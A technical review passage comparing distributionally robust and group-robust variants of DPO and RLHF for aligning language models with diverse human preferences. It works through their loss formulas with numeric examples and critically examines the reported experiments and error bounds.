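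The example in Wu and colleagues' own paper confirms this. One pair is correctly labelled and has a loss of 0.1, and the other has a flipped label and a loss of 1.0. At $\beta' = 0.1$ the correct pair gets almost all the weight, and the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2, whereas a worst-case weighting would have raised it.

Discounting surprising labels is sensible if they are mistakes, but if they are sincere, the minority loses influence that it would have kept under ordinary DPO. On the 80–20 prompt, Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ has no finite best fit, because the loss keeps falling as the policy favours the majority's answer more strongly. At $\beta' = 2$, the largest value Wu and colleagues mention as an example, the best fit has $\sigma$ at 0.94, as if only 6% of people had dissented.

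Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in part of Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 dialogues between people and an assistant. They trained Pythia-2.8B and checked how often it ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the annotators. With no added flips, Dr. DPO scored 66.2% and DPO 63.6%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the scores fell to 58.8% and 55.2%. GPT-4 also compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. With 40% flipped, Dr. DPO won 61.7% of these comparisons and DPO 49.0%.

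Dr. DPO's win rate was higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none flipped (56.7%), even though its accuracy was lower. It is hard to explain why worse labels would produce better responses, so the win rates are probably quite noisy. Wu and colleagues take the gain in accuracy on the original data as a sign that HH already contains mislabelled pairs. They may be right, but sincere disagreement between annotators would produce the same gain, because a model that discounts minority labels in training will better predict the majority labels in the test set.

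### WDPO: small changes to the pairs themselves

KLDPO can reweight the pairs in the dataset but cannot add new ones. WDPO, the second algorithm from Xu and colleagues, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the data has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. WDPO's uncertainty set includes datasets whose pairs differ slightly from the originals.

Searching all such datasets is impractical, so WDPO uses an approximation. Let $g_i$ be the size of the gradient of pair $i$'s loss with respect to its input $z_i$. Moving the input by a small distance $\delta_i$ raises the loss by at most about $g_i\delta_i$. If the root mean square of all the movements may not exceed $\rho_o$, the largest possible rise in the average loss is $\rho_o$ times the root mean square of the $g_i$. WDPO adds that amount as a penalty:

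$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \rho_o\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \big\|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}$$

If the four pairs had gradients of size 1, 1, 1 and 3, the root mean square would be 1.73, and the penalty at $\rho_o = 0.01$ would be 0.017. Training can lower the penalty by making the policy's losses less sensitive to small changes in the input. The theorem behind the approximation applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so WDPO is a method for small shifts.

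Ordinary training differentiates the loss once, with respect to the parameters. WDPO first differentiates the loss with respect to the input to obtain the penalty, then differentiates the penalty with respect to the parameters. For example, if a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\theta z)$, the gradient with respect to the input $z$ is $-\theta\,\sigma(-\theta z)$. This gradient still contains $\theta$, so the optimizer must differentiate it again to calculate how changing $\theta$ would change the penalty. In a language model, the software has to store the steps of the first differentiation and work backwards through them, which takes more memory and time. KLDPO needs only the losses, which ordinary training already computes.

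The kind of shift WDPO protects against depends on which part of the input moves. Words are discrete, so an algorithm that needs a gradient has to work with the numerical vectors that represent them, and a small movement of those vectors resembles a small change in wording. A change in taste is different, because a person who prefers the short vaccine answer has seen the same two texts as everyone else but would reverse the label. If the label can vary continuously between 0 and 1, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to it equals the size of the policy's margin, the bracketed difference in the DPO loss. The penalty then discourages strong preferences in the policy, which comes closer to protecting against a preference shift.

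### What the experiments with KLDPO and WDPO measured

Xu and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, the first with GPT-2 and a dataset of texts labelled by emotion. They trained a classifier to score how strongly a text expressed each of five emotions, then combined its scores for anger and fear into a reward. In training, anger had a weight of 0.1, so the simulated annotators mostly preferred fearful text. They then tested the models on rewards that gave anger increasing weight. DPO did best when the test reward was close to the training one and got worse as anger's weight grew, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and outperformed it under the shift. The pattern was the same whether the reward added the two scores or multiplied them.

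This tests a preference shift directly, since the task stays the same and only the preferences change. But it is a small test, with an old model, simple texts, and a single number to describe the whole disagreement.

The second set used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 attributes of a response. Xu and colleagues took prompts from HelpSteer2, had the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write two responses to each, and labelled the pairs by an equal mix of two attributes. They did this for three mixes, one of which paired truthfulness with complexity. They then scored the trained models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. For each mix, at least three of these five measures had not been used in training. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures for all three mixes.

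The unseen attributes are fairly close to the seen ones. A correct answer is usually also honest and helpful, so a model that writes better answers in general would improve on every measure. None of the five tests rewards something the training mix discouraged, such as brevity after training on complexity. The robust methods also won on attributes in the training mix, so some of their advantage may come from less overfitting, which would help even without a shift.

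For the third set, the policies generated ten responses per prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores formed a preference pair. The trained models were then evaluated on the Open LLM Leaderboard tests, which have no preference labels. The table gives the share of the available score, from 0 to 1, for the two larger models. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, BBH contains assorted difficult tasks, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MuSR requires several steps of reasoning, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

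| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3B, WDPO (ρₒ = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
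| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO greatly improves scores on instruction following and mathematics, but it substantially lowers the MuSR score at 8B. WDPO improves clearly only on IFEval. With the one-billion-parameter model, most differences are within 0.02, but KLDPO raises the IFEval score from 0.48 to as much as 0.56.

The comparison omits the models' scores before preference training. An 8B model tuned to follow instructions scored 0.03 on mathematics after DPO, which suggests that DPO damaged the model, or at least the format of its answers. With such a small $\tau$, KLDPO may have done better partly because it changed the model less. The starting scores would show whether it did. A higher mathematics score is also weak evidence of how well a model serves users whose tastes the training data missed.

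Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO at 8B, citing limited compute and KLDPO's better scalability, so the results don't show how WDPO would perform at that size. In all three sets, both the training preferences and the shifted ones came from classifiers or reward models. The experiments therefore measure robustness to a change between scoring functions rather than between groups of people.

### How large should the radius be?

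Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tested a wide range of radii. Their main concern was new kinds of prompt, but their method reweights whole pairs, including the labels. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The worst case within a radius $\rho$ moves a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the lowest-loss pairs to the highest-loss pair. In the four-pair example, a radius of 0.1 raises the last pair's weight from 25% to 35% and the average loss from 0.65 to 0.83. At a radius of 0.75 or more, the last pair has all the weight.

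The algorithm draws a batch of pairs, solves for the worst weights within it and takes a training step with them. The worst case in a small batch can differ from the worst case in the full dataset, because a rare kind of pair appears in few batches. Mandal and colleagues proved that the resulting bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, where $n$ is now the batch size. Increasing the batch from 16 pairs to 1,024 reduces that quantity about fivefold.

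They applied this to reward models, to DPO and to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The table shows the results, in percentages, for the first two with Google's Gemma-2b-it, trained on 400,000 items from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The reward model's scores are averages on RewardBench. The DPO scores are for held-out Unified-Feedback data and two outside test sets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench.

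| Radius | Reward model: RewardBench | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH Alignment | DPO: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best reward model gained 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors, but lost almost 12 points when its radius was doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. At a radius of 1.0, its accuracy was below chance. DPO tolerated much larger radii and gained up to 3.3 points on MT-Bench. Its best radius was 0.4 on MT-Bench and 0.8 on HHH Alignment, and a developer who doesn't know how future users will differ has no obvious way to choose between these values. Robust PPO raised or lowered most scores by about a point.

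DPO's score on held-out data from the training distribution also rose with the radius. Protection against a shift normally lowers performance somewhat when no shift occurs, so something else explains this gain. Extra weight on difficult pairs may help a small model learn more from the same data.

Mandal and colleagues highlight reasoning, where the reward model's score rose from 66.8% to 71.4% at a radius of 0.2. They also report a gain of 23.4 points on one subset of the reasoning questions, but this is a poor guide to what the method usually achieves. It comes from a single run at a radius of 0.4, where the reasoning score averaged only 52.1% over five runs.

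### DPO-PRO: uncertainty about the labels only

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that an uncertainty set over entire pairs is too broad. The policy is then trained against odd mixtures of prompts and responses that may never occur in use, even though the uncertainty is about which responses people prefer. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore varies only the probability that people prefer the first response to the second.

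Suppose the data put this probability at $q$. The worst case can move it to any value $p$ with $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$, and the most damaging move is always away from the response that the policy favours. If the policy favours the first response, the worst case is

$$\hat p = \max\big\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\}$$

and if it favours the second, the square root is added instead, up to a limit of 1. There is nothing to search for, so the calculation takes almost no time.

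For the 80–20 vaccine prompt and $\rho = 0.1$, the square root is 0.13, and a policy that favours the long answer trains as if only 67% of people preferred it. On a 60–40 prompt, the square root is 0.15, and a policy that favours the majority's answer trains as if only 45% of people preferred it, so it can lower its loss by favouring that answer less. A policy that favours the minority's answer can also lower its loss by favouring that answer less, so the loss is lowest when the policy favours neither. With $\rho = 0.1$, this happens for every split closer to even than about 65–35.

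DPO-PRO amounts to ordinary DPO plus a penalty proportional to the size of the policy's margin, and the penalty is heaviest when people are nearly evenly divided. It thus keeps the policy near its reference model on contested questions, as KLDPO does, but it uses evidence of disagreement, whereas KLDPO uses only the loss.

DPO-PRO needs that evidence because, with one label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the square root is zero and the method becomes ordinary DPO. It would have made no difference for most of the InstructGPT comparisons, which had one annotator each. A developer can replace the labels with values such as 0.9 and 0.1, but then every pair is treated as equally uncertain. Repeated human votes would supply a real $q$. Repeated judgments by a language model would too, if its disagreements match those of people.

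The main experiment trained Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with a reward model supplying the "true" preferences. The noise replaced each preference probability $q$ with $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha(1-q)$, where $\alpha$ is the flip rate. Each cell below gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one, then the average reward-model score.

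| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 / 877 | 36.2 / 729 | 27.0 / 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 / 898 | 38.8 / 754 | 25.5 / 419 |
| DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.008) | 43.2 / 924 | 35.2 / 713 | 28.8 / 447 |
| DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.03) | 41.7 / 913 | 33.3 / 695 | 29.0 / 500 |
| DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1) | 40.3 / 781 | 33.5 / 656 | 28.0 / 499 |

At 30% noise, DPO-PRO does worse than both other methods on both measures. The text of *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* nevertheless claims that it leads at all noise levels on the measures based on the reward model. A later paper by the same group, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), prints the same figures and correctly reports that DPO-PRO does slightly worse at 30%.

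DPO-PRO leads at a 60% flip rate, but that setting is strange because the labels then favour the worse response on every pair. If 90% of people prefer a response, for example, the probability that the label favours it falls to 42% after flipping. All the probabilities lie between 40% and 60%, where DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ learns no preference, so its lead probably comes from ignoring labels that are misleading on balance. The nearly identical rewards at the two larger radii (500 and 499) fit that explanation, since both settings would leave the policy close to where it started. Ignoring the labels is useful if they are bad, but a uniform flip rate doesn't imitate a minority that differs from the majority only on particular questions.

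Kim and colleagues also tested DPO-PRO on a public health problem, using a simulation of a telephone programme that the non-profit ARMMAN runs for mothers. Health workers in the simulation could call 210 of 2,100 women each week. The language model turned a written priority, such as reaching young mothers with low incomes, into a formula for deciding whom to call. On formulas that people had written for the same priorities, DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797, depending on the radius, and DPO scored 5,465. When an AI judged the results, DPO-PRO was ahead of DPO at some radii and behind at others.

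All the preference-trained models scored higher on the human-written formulas after 30% of the labels were flipped. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels, which came from a language model, were noisy to begin with and that extra noise discouraged overfitting. If so, the "no noise" condition wasn't a clean baseline, and the experiment gives only weak evidence about what DPO-PRO protects against.

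### Regression on rewards and the proven error rates

Xu and colleagues also studied how much data robust training needs. Parameters trained on a finite dataset differ from those that unlimited data would give. For ordinary DPO, they proved that this error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. For KLDPO and WDPO, they could prove only $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many pairs for DPO and 16 times as many for the two robust methods, which would mean growing a dataset of 60,000 pairs to 960,000.

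These are upper bounds, so the actual error can be much smaller. The slower rate reflects a difficulty in the proof. For ordinary DPO, one can directly bound the random error in the gradient of the average loss. The worst-case loss includes a maximum over distributions, which prevents this, so Xu and colleagues bounded the error in the loss and converted it into an error in the parameters. The conversion takes a square root, which turns $n^{-1/2}$ into $n^{-1/4}$. They left open whether a faster rate is possible.

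Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, claim to have answered it. Their method, DRO-REBEL, builds on an algorithm called REBEL that works in rounds. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy trains so that the change in its log-odds between the two matches the difference in their scores:

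$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_2\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_t}$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\eta$ is a step size. If the scores are 2 and 1 and $\eta = 1$, the policy should multiply the odds of the first response over the second by $e$, or about 2.7. DRO-REBEL minimises the worst-case value of this squared error, measuring the shift in the data with the Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence or the chi-squared divergence.

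The squared-error loss is easier to analyse than the DPO loss. The logistic function flattens when the policy's preference is strong, with a slope of 0.25 at a margin of zero but only 0.007 at a margin of 5, so the DPO loss then contains little information about the parameters. The squared-error loss has the same curvature everywhere, which improves the constants in the bounds. Sahu and Wells also obtain a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for ordinary DPO, using a different method of proof. They state the result as $d/n$ for the squared estimation error, where $d$ is the number of features, and say that the same argument gives this rate for WDPO and KLDPO.

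The faster rate needs additional technical conditions, including limits on how irregularly the worst case can change. If they hold, the factor of 16 came from the earlier proof and not from robustness itself. Sahu and Wells also identify a gap in that proof. It uses an inequality that holds for parameters fixed in advance, but applies it to parameters chosen by looking at the data. In the same way, ten heads in ten tosses would be remarkable for a coin chosen beforehand but unsurprising for the luckiest of a thousand coins. Their own proof covers all possible parameters at once.

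Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods in the emotion and ArmoRM tests and in a third test based on the HH dataset. The first two tests repeat the designs of Xu and colleagues, so they also rely on artificial preferences. Training also depends on a reward model throughout, and if that model undervalues short answers, reweighting its scores cannot supply the missing preference for them.

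Both rates measure how quickly training approaches the best robust policy for a given uncertainty set. They don't measure how well a policy serves people outside the training data, and even the best robust policy may suit a particular user badly. The proofs assume that the paired responses vary along every feature the policy can use, under every distribution in the set. This assumption fails for formatting if no training pair contrasts a plain answer with a heavily formatted one. It becomes harder to satisfy as the radius grows, because a larger set can include distributions concentrated on a few pairs, which can't vary along many features.

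## Training for the worst-served group

KLDPO uses only the loss, so it cannot distinguish a mistaken label from a minority taste. Knowing which group of people each label came from helps, because one mistaken label barely changes the average loss of a group with 500 pairs, while a taste that most of the group shares can raise it a lot. Several methods therefore divide the data into groups and train the policy for the group with the highest average loss.

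### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that every preference pair comes with a group label, such as the annotator's country. They write the label into the prompt, so the same question can have one preferred response for Nigeria and another for Japan. If $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on the pairs from group $g$, the objective is

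$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ cannot be negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because the worst possible weighting puts everything on the group with the highest loss. This is DRO with an uncertainty set that contains every mixture of the groups and nothing else. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of responses to the same prompt.

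Each training step picks a group at random, in proportion to its size, and then picks one of its pairs. If the loss on that pair is $\ell$, the algorithm updates the group's weight by

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Here $N$ is the total number of pairs, $N_g$ is the number in the group, and $\eta$ is a step size. The algorithm then takes an ordinary DPO step on the same pair, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

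Suppose one group has 800 pairs and another has 200, both start with a weight of 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$. A pair from the small group with a loss of 1.0 multiplies that group's weight by 1.65, raising it to 0.62 after rescaling. A pair from the large group with a loss of 0.4 would raise the large group's weight only to 0.51. The small group is sampled a quarter as often, but the factor $N/N_g$ makes each of its updates four times as strong for the same loss, so over many steps the weights depend on the groups' losses, not their sizes.

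A group's weight depends on all its losses so far. This weight multiplies the factor DPO already applies to each pair, so a pair the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin contributes little even if its group has a large weight.

Ramesh and colleagues also prove that the ordinary solution of the RLHF objective, computed for each labelled prompt, solves the worst-group version too. The group label in the prompt lets the policy answer two groups differently, so a policy flexible enough to give every group its best responses gains nothing from the group weights. The weights matter when data, training time or model capacity is limited, because they then determine which group's errors training corrects first.

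A high loss doesn't always mean that a group is badly served. Suppose 95% of the people in group A agree about every pair, while group B always splits 60–40. The lowest expected loss that any policy can reach is 0.20 for A and 0.67 for B. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.69, which is already close to B's minimum. Because the objective counts only the highest loss, reducing A's loss from 0.67 to 0.20 doesn't improve it. The weights also keep moving towards B, even though training can't remove the disagreement within B.

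Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative. They suggest minimising a weighted average of the average loss and the worst group's loss, where $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst group. Any value of $\chi$ below 1 rewards further improvement for group A. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

They also prove that after $T$ steps the gap between the trained policy and the best robust one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes the loss is convex, which is true if training changes only the model's final layer. Halving the smallest group's share of the data doubles the number of steps needed for the same guarantee.

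### Two artificial groups and five countries

Ramesh and colleagues began with a simulation of two groups and 300 preference pairs, repeated with 20 random seeds. They compared group-robust training with ordinary training and with a fixed correction that weights each pair inversely to its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, with an 80–20 split, the fixed correction did almost as well as group-robust training. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, the correction changed nothing, and group-robust training had a lower worst-group loss.

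The researchers also tested a robust version of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). IPO is a relative of DPO that trains the policy towards a fixed margin, whereas DPO always rewards a larger one. In some simulations, robust IPO overfitted and made worse choices for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did.

The researchers tested robust training on real opinions, using survey questions from the GlobalOpinionQA dataset for five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country and listed the possible answers. The country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and a random other answer was the rejected one. The researchers trained Google's Gemma-2B with ordinary and robust IPO, five times each. Robust IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the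 gap between countries.

The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that were behind before preference training began. These were Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan had the most data, so a correction for dataset size would have reduced its weight.

This is an early result with a small model and small test sets. A tenth of the questions went to testing, about 31 for China, so a single question changes China's accuracy by about 3 points. The labels also leave out disagreement within each country. If 40% of Nigerians chose one answer and 35% another, the pair would record only the preference of the 40%. The experiment therefore measures how well a model predicts the most popular answer in a named country, and predicting that answer better doesn't help the 35% who chose differently.

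### Inferring the groups: MaxMin-RLHF

Many datasets have no group labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the preferences instead. According to Xu and colleagues, it uses expectation-maximization to learn reward functions for different sub-populations, then trains a policy on them with a max-min objective, which raises the reward of whichever sub-population has the least.

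Expectation-maximization starts from provisional reward models, calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, retrains every reward model with more weight on its likely members, and repeats. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.8, and another gives each a probability of 0.4. After five choices, the evidence favours the first model by 32 to 1, so the annotator belongs to its group with a probability of 97%. After one choice, the probability is only 67%. Reliable grouping therefore needs several labels from the same person and a record of who gave them, and pooled datasets often lack that record. The developer must also choose the number of groups.

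Another difficulty is that the max-min step compares rewards between groups, and preference pairs alone cannot determine which group is worse off. Suppose the majority values a long vaccine answer at 1.0, a medium one at 0.6 and a short one at 0.2, and the minority values them at 0, 0.6 and 0.9. With an 80–20 split, the long answer has the highest average reward, but the medium answer has the highest minimum, 0.6, so the max-min objective selects it. Adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because Bradley-Terry depends only on differences between rewards. But the long answer now has the highest minimum, 1.0, so the max-min objective selects that one instead. The developer has to put the reward models on a common scale, and the result depends on which scale they choose.

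Ramesh and colleagues' approach avoids this problem because it compares losses, which measure how well the policy predicts each group's labels. But it has the opposite weakness, described above, that a group can have a high loss simply because its members disagree with one another.

### TPO: shifts between and within groups

Reweighting groups leaves the data inside each group unchanged. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) also allows for changes within groups. It trains against shifts in the mix of groups, the prompts each group writes and the labels its members give, with a separate radius limiting each kind of shift. It keeps the response pairs fixed.

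For the labels, the worst case may reverse up to a share $\rho_S$ of the opinion on each pair. If $M$ is the policy's margin in favour of the preferred response, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(M) \;+\; \rho_S \max(0, M)$$

The added term is simple because reversing a label raises the DPO loss by exactly the margin, $M$. At a margin of 2 and $\rho_S = 0.1$, the penalty raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.33. Unlike the plain DPO loss, the penalized loss is lowest at a finite margin. The penalty also works when each pair has only one label, a case in which DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. However, it treats contested and undisputed pairs the same way.

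When the policy agrees with the label, this loss equals $1-\rho_S$ times the loss on the recorded label plus $\rho_S$ times the loss on the reversed label. Conservative DPO uses the same formula to correct for mislabelled pairs. So the part of TPO intended for shifts in preference is nearly identical to a correction for annotators' mistakes, and it contains no information about who disagrees or about what.

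TPO simulates changes in a prompt's wording by shifting its embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. It searches for a small shift $\delta$ that raises the loss, with a penalty on the size of $\delta$, and does not change the responses.

Each training iteration has the following order:

1. The algorithm draws a small batch of pairs from every group.
2. It moves the prompt embeddings of each pair in the direction that raises the loss.
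3. It computes each group's average loss on the moved prompts, including the label-flip penalty.
4. It multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of that loss times a step size, then brings the weights back within the permitted distance of the groups' shares in the training data.
5. It updates the policy on the weighted loss, with the prompt movements and the weights held fixed.

The last step holds the movements fixed, which avoids the second differentiation that makes WDPO computationally demanding. In the emotion experiments, Jian and Yang moved each prompt only once, by 0.001 times the gradient. Unless gradients are large, this movement stays well inside the permitted radius, and widening the radius has no effect. This may explain why accuracy levelled off quickly as they increased the radius.

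Because TPO limits the weights, it is more conservative than the method of Ramesh and colleagues, which can give one group nearly all the weight. With a radius of 0.1, a group that supplies 3% of the data can have a weight of at most 13% under TPO.

### An error bound set by the smallest group

Jian and Yang prove a bound on how far the learned parameters lie from those that unlimited data would give. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it shrinks as

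$$n_{\min}^{-1/4}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pairs in the smallest group. A developer with 10,000 pairs, of which 300 come from the smallest group, would need 4,800 from that group to halve the bound. Once that group determines the bound, more data from any other group leaves it unchanged. If the bound depended on the full 10,000 pairs in the same way, it would be about 2.4 times smaller.

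The slow rate comes from the same proof step as the slow rate for KLDPO and WDPO, and the actual error may again be smaller. The proof also requires pairs that vary along every feature the policy uses, and here this must hold for every permitted mix of groups and every worst-case change to the prompts. Jian and Yang list this requirement among the paper's limitations.

### A second test of WDPO and Dr. DPO

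The main experiment in *TPO* extends the emotion test of Xu and colleagues. Jian and Yang used the first four tokens of short social-media texts as prompts and sampled eight completions for each. A reward model scored the completions for anger and fear, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair. In the training data, anger had a weight of 0.2 and fear 0.8. For the preference-shift test, they swapped these weights.

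The dataset doesn't label groups of people, so Jian and Yang used an algorithm to sort the texts into six clusters. These made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. In the test with a changed mix, all six had equal shares. Another test replaced up to one word per prompt with a synonym, and the last combined all three shifts.

The table gives the comparison methods' accuracy under the preference shift, which is the percentage of pairs the trained model ranked correctly. Each cell has the mean and standard deviation over three runs. "Group weights only" is TPO without its other two parts. Jian and Yang use this version to represent the method of Ramesh and colleagues.

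| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst cluster | LLaMA-3.2-1B, average | LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.93 ± 0.49 | 78.16 ± 1.99 | 86.91 ± 0.22 | 81.42 ± 2.43 |
| WDPO | 84.01 ± 0.65 | 81.46 ± 1.83 | 85.28 ± 0.96 | 79.73 ± 1.82 |
| Dr. DPO | 82.24 ± 0.44 | 75.86 ± 1.65 | 82.87 ± 1.26 | 78.87 ± 2.21 |
| Group weights only | 82.31 ± 0.22 | 79.24 ± 0.12 | 86.94 ± 0.21 | 81.22 ± 2.31 |

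WDPO scores about one point higher than plain DPO on the Qwen model and 1.6 points lower on the LLaMA model. Xu and colleagues found a consistent advantage for WDPO in their version of the test, so the advantage seems to depend on the model or the settings. Dr. DPO scores lower than plain DPO on both models. A reward model supplied these labels without random errors, so Dr. DPO had no mistakes to discount.

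Jian and Yang ran all the baselines themselves, and they had more reason to tune their own method well. But they tuned the baselines by the same measure as their own method, average accuracy on unshifted validation data, and used the original papers' default settings where no comparable range applied. Poor tuning would hurt WDPO more than plain DPO, since WDPO has an extra radius to set. An independent test could show whether poor tuning explains the LLaMA result.

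On the Qwen model, TPO led plain DPO by the following margins, in percentage points. The brackets give the standard deviations of TPO, then DPO.

| Test | Lead in average accuracy | Lead in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.08 (0.70, 0.32) | 7.34 (0.24, 0.87) |
| Changed mix of clusters | 2.81 (0.99, 0.15) | 5.50 (0.62, 0.92) |
| Changed prompts | 2.30 (0.86, 0.46) | 5.58 (1.32, 1.10) |
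| Changed preferences | 2.51 (1.13, 0.49) | 4.18 (2.84, 1.99) |
| All three changes | 2.65 (0.78, 0.92) | 3.54 (1.84, 0.51) |

Without a shift, the lead in average accuracy is far smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the other leads are large compared with that variation, although three runs give only a rough estimate of it. The worst-cluster lead under changed preferences is the least certain of these. On the LLaMA model, TPO led by 0.9 to 1.8 points in average accuracy, but its lead in the worst cluster mostly disappeared. There it was 0.06 points ahead when the mix of clusters changed (standard deviations of 1.14 and 1.92) and 0.11 points behind when preferences changed (standard deviations of 1.75 and 2.43).

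Group weights alone achieved little, even in the test designed for them. When the mix of groups changed, they raised worst-cluster accuracy on the Qwen model from 76.15% to 76.76% but made almost no difference on the LLaMA model (83.39%, compared with 83.44% without them). One reason may be that the weights could not move far enough. Going from the training mix to equal shares means shifting 32% of the total weight, but the largest radius Jian and Yang tried was 20%, so the test mix lay outside the uncertainty set. The variant also differs from the method of Ramesh and colleagues, which it represents, because the prompts, as described, contain no cluster label. The result is therefore weak evidence against their method.

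Moving the prompt embeddings accounts for most of the gain on the Qwen model. Under changed preferences, that part alone reached 85.02% on average and 83.03% in the worst cluster, compared with 85.44% and 82.34% for the full method. The label-flip penalty, which was intended for this shift, reached 83.28% and 79.99% on its own. Moving the embeddings was intended for changes in wording, so its larger effect here suggests that it improves training more generally.

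The preference shift may have been mild. If anger and fear usually favoured opposite completions, a model trained mainly to prefer fearful text should rank most pairs wrongly once anger has a weight of 0.8. Plain DPO still ranked 83% and 87% of them correctly, only about 4 and 2 points lower than without the shift. Most test pairs probably contrasted a strongly emotional completion with a bland one, and both mixes of weights favour the emotional one. If so, the test contains few of the disagreements that matter for the coverage gap.

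Jian and Yang repeated the comparison between TPO and plain DPO on models with 3 billion parameters. Under changed preferences, TPO led by an average of 6.2 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 4.6 with LLaMA-3.2-3B. After plain DPO, both models did worse than the smaller models in their families, even when preferences had not changed. In that case, Qwen2.5-3B scored 78.60%, compared with 86.87% for the smaller Qwen model. Larger models normally learn such a simple task more easily, so part of TPO's bigger lead may come from a weak baseline.

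### What group labels leave out

A group's average loss can hide its worst-served members. Suppose 90 people in one group have a loss of 0.2 and the other ten have a loss of 2.0, for an average of 0.38. In a second group, everyone has a loss of 0.5. Group-robust training gives more weight to the second group, although the ten people with the highest losses all belong to the first. TPO's label-flip penalty makes the policy less confident across the first group, but it doesn't train the policy on what those ten people want.

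The groups may be sets of texts or topics rather than people. The clusters in the emotion test contain similar texts, and in a separate experiment Jian and Yang grouped training data by the categories of the UltraFeedback dataset. Ramesh and colleagues suggest using their method for subjects such as mathematics and physics. Grouping this way can usefully protect difficult topics, but it doesn't protect neglected users. For example, someone who wants short answers on every topic contributes a few pairs to each cluster and is a minority in all of them.

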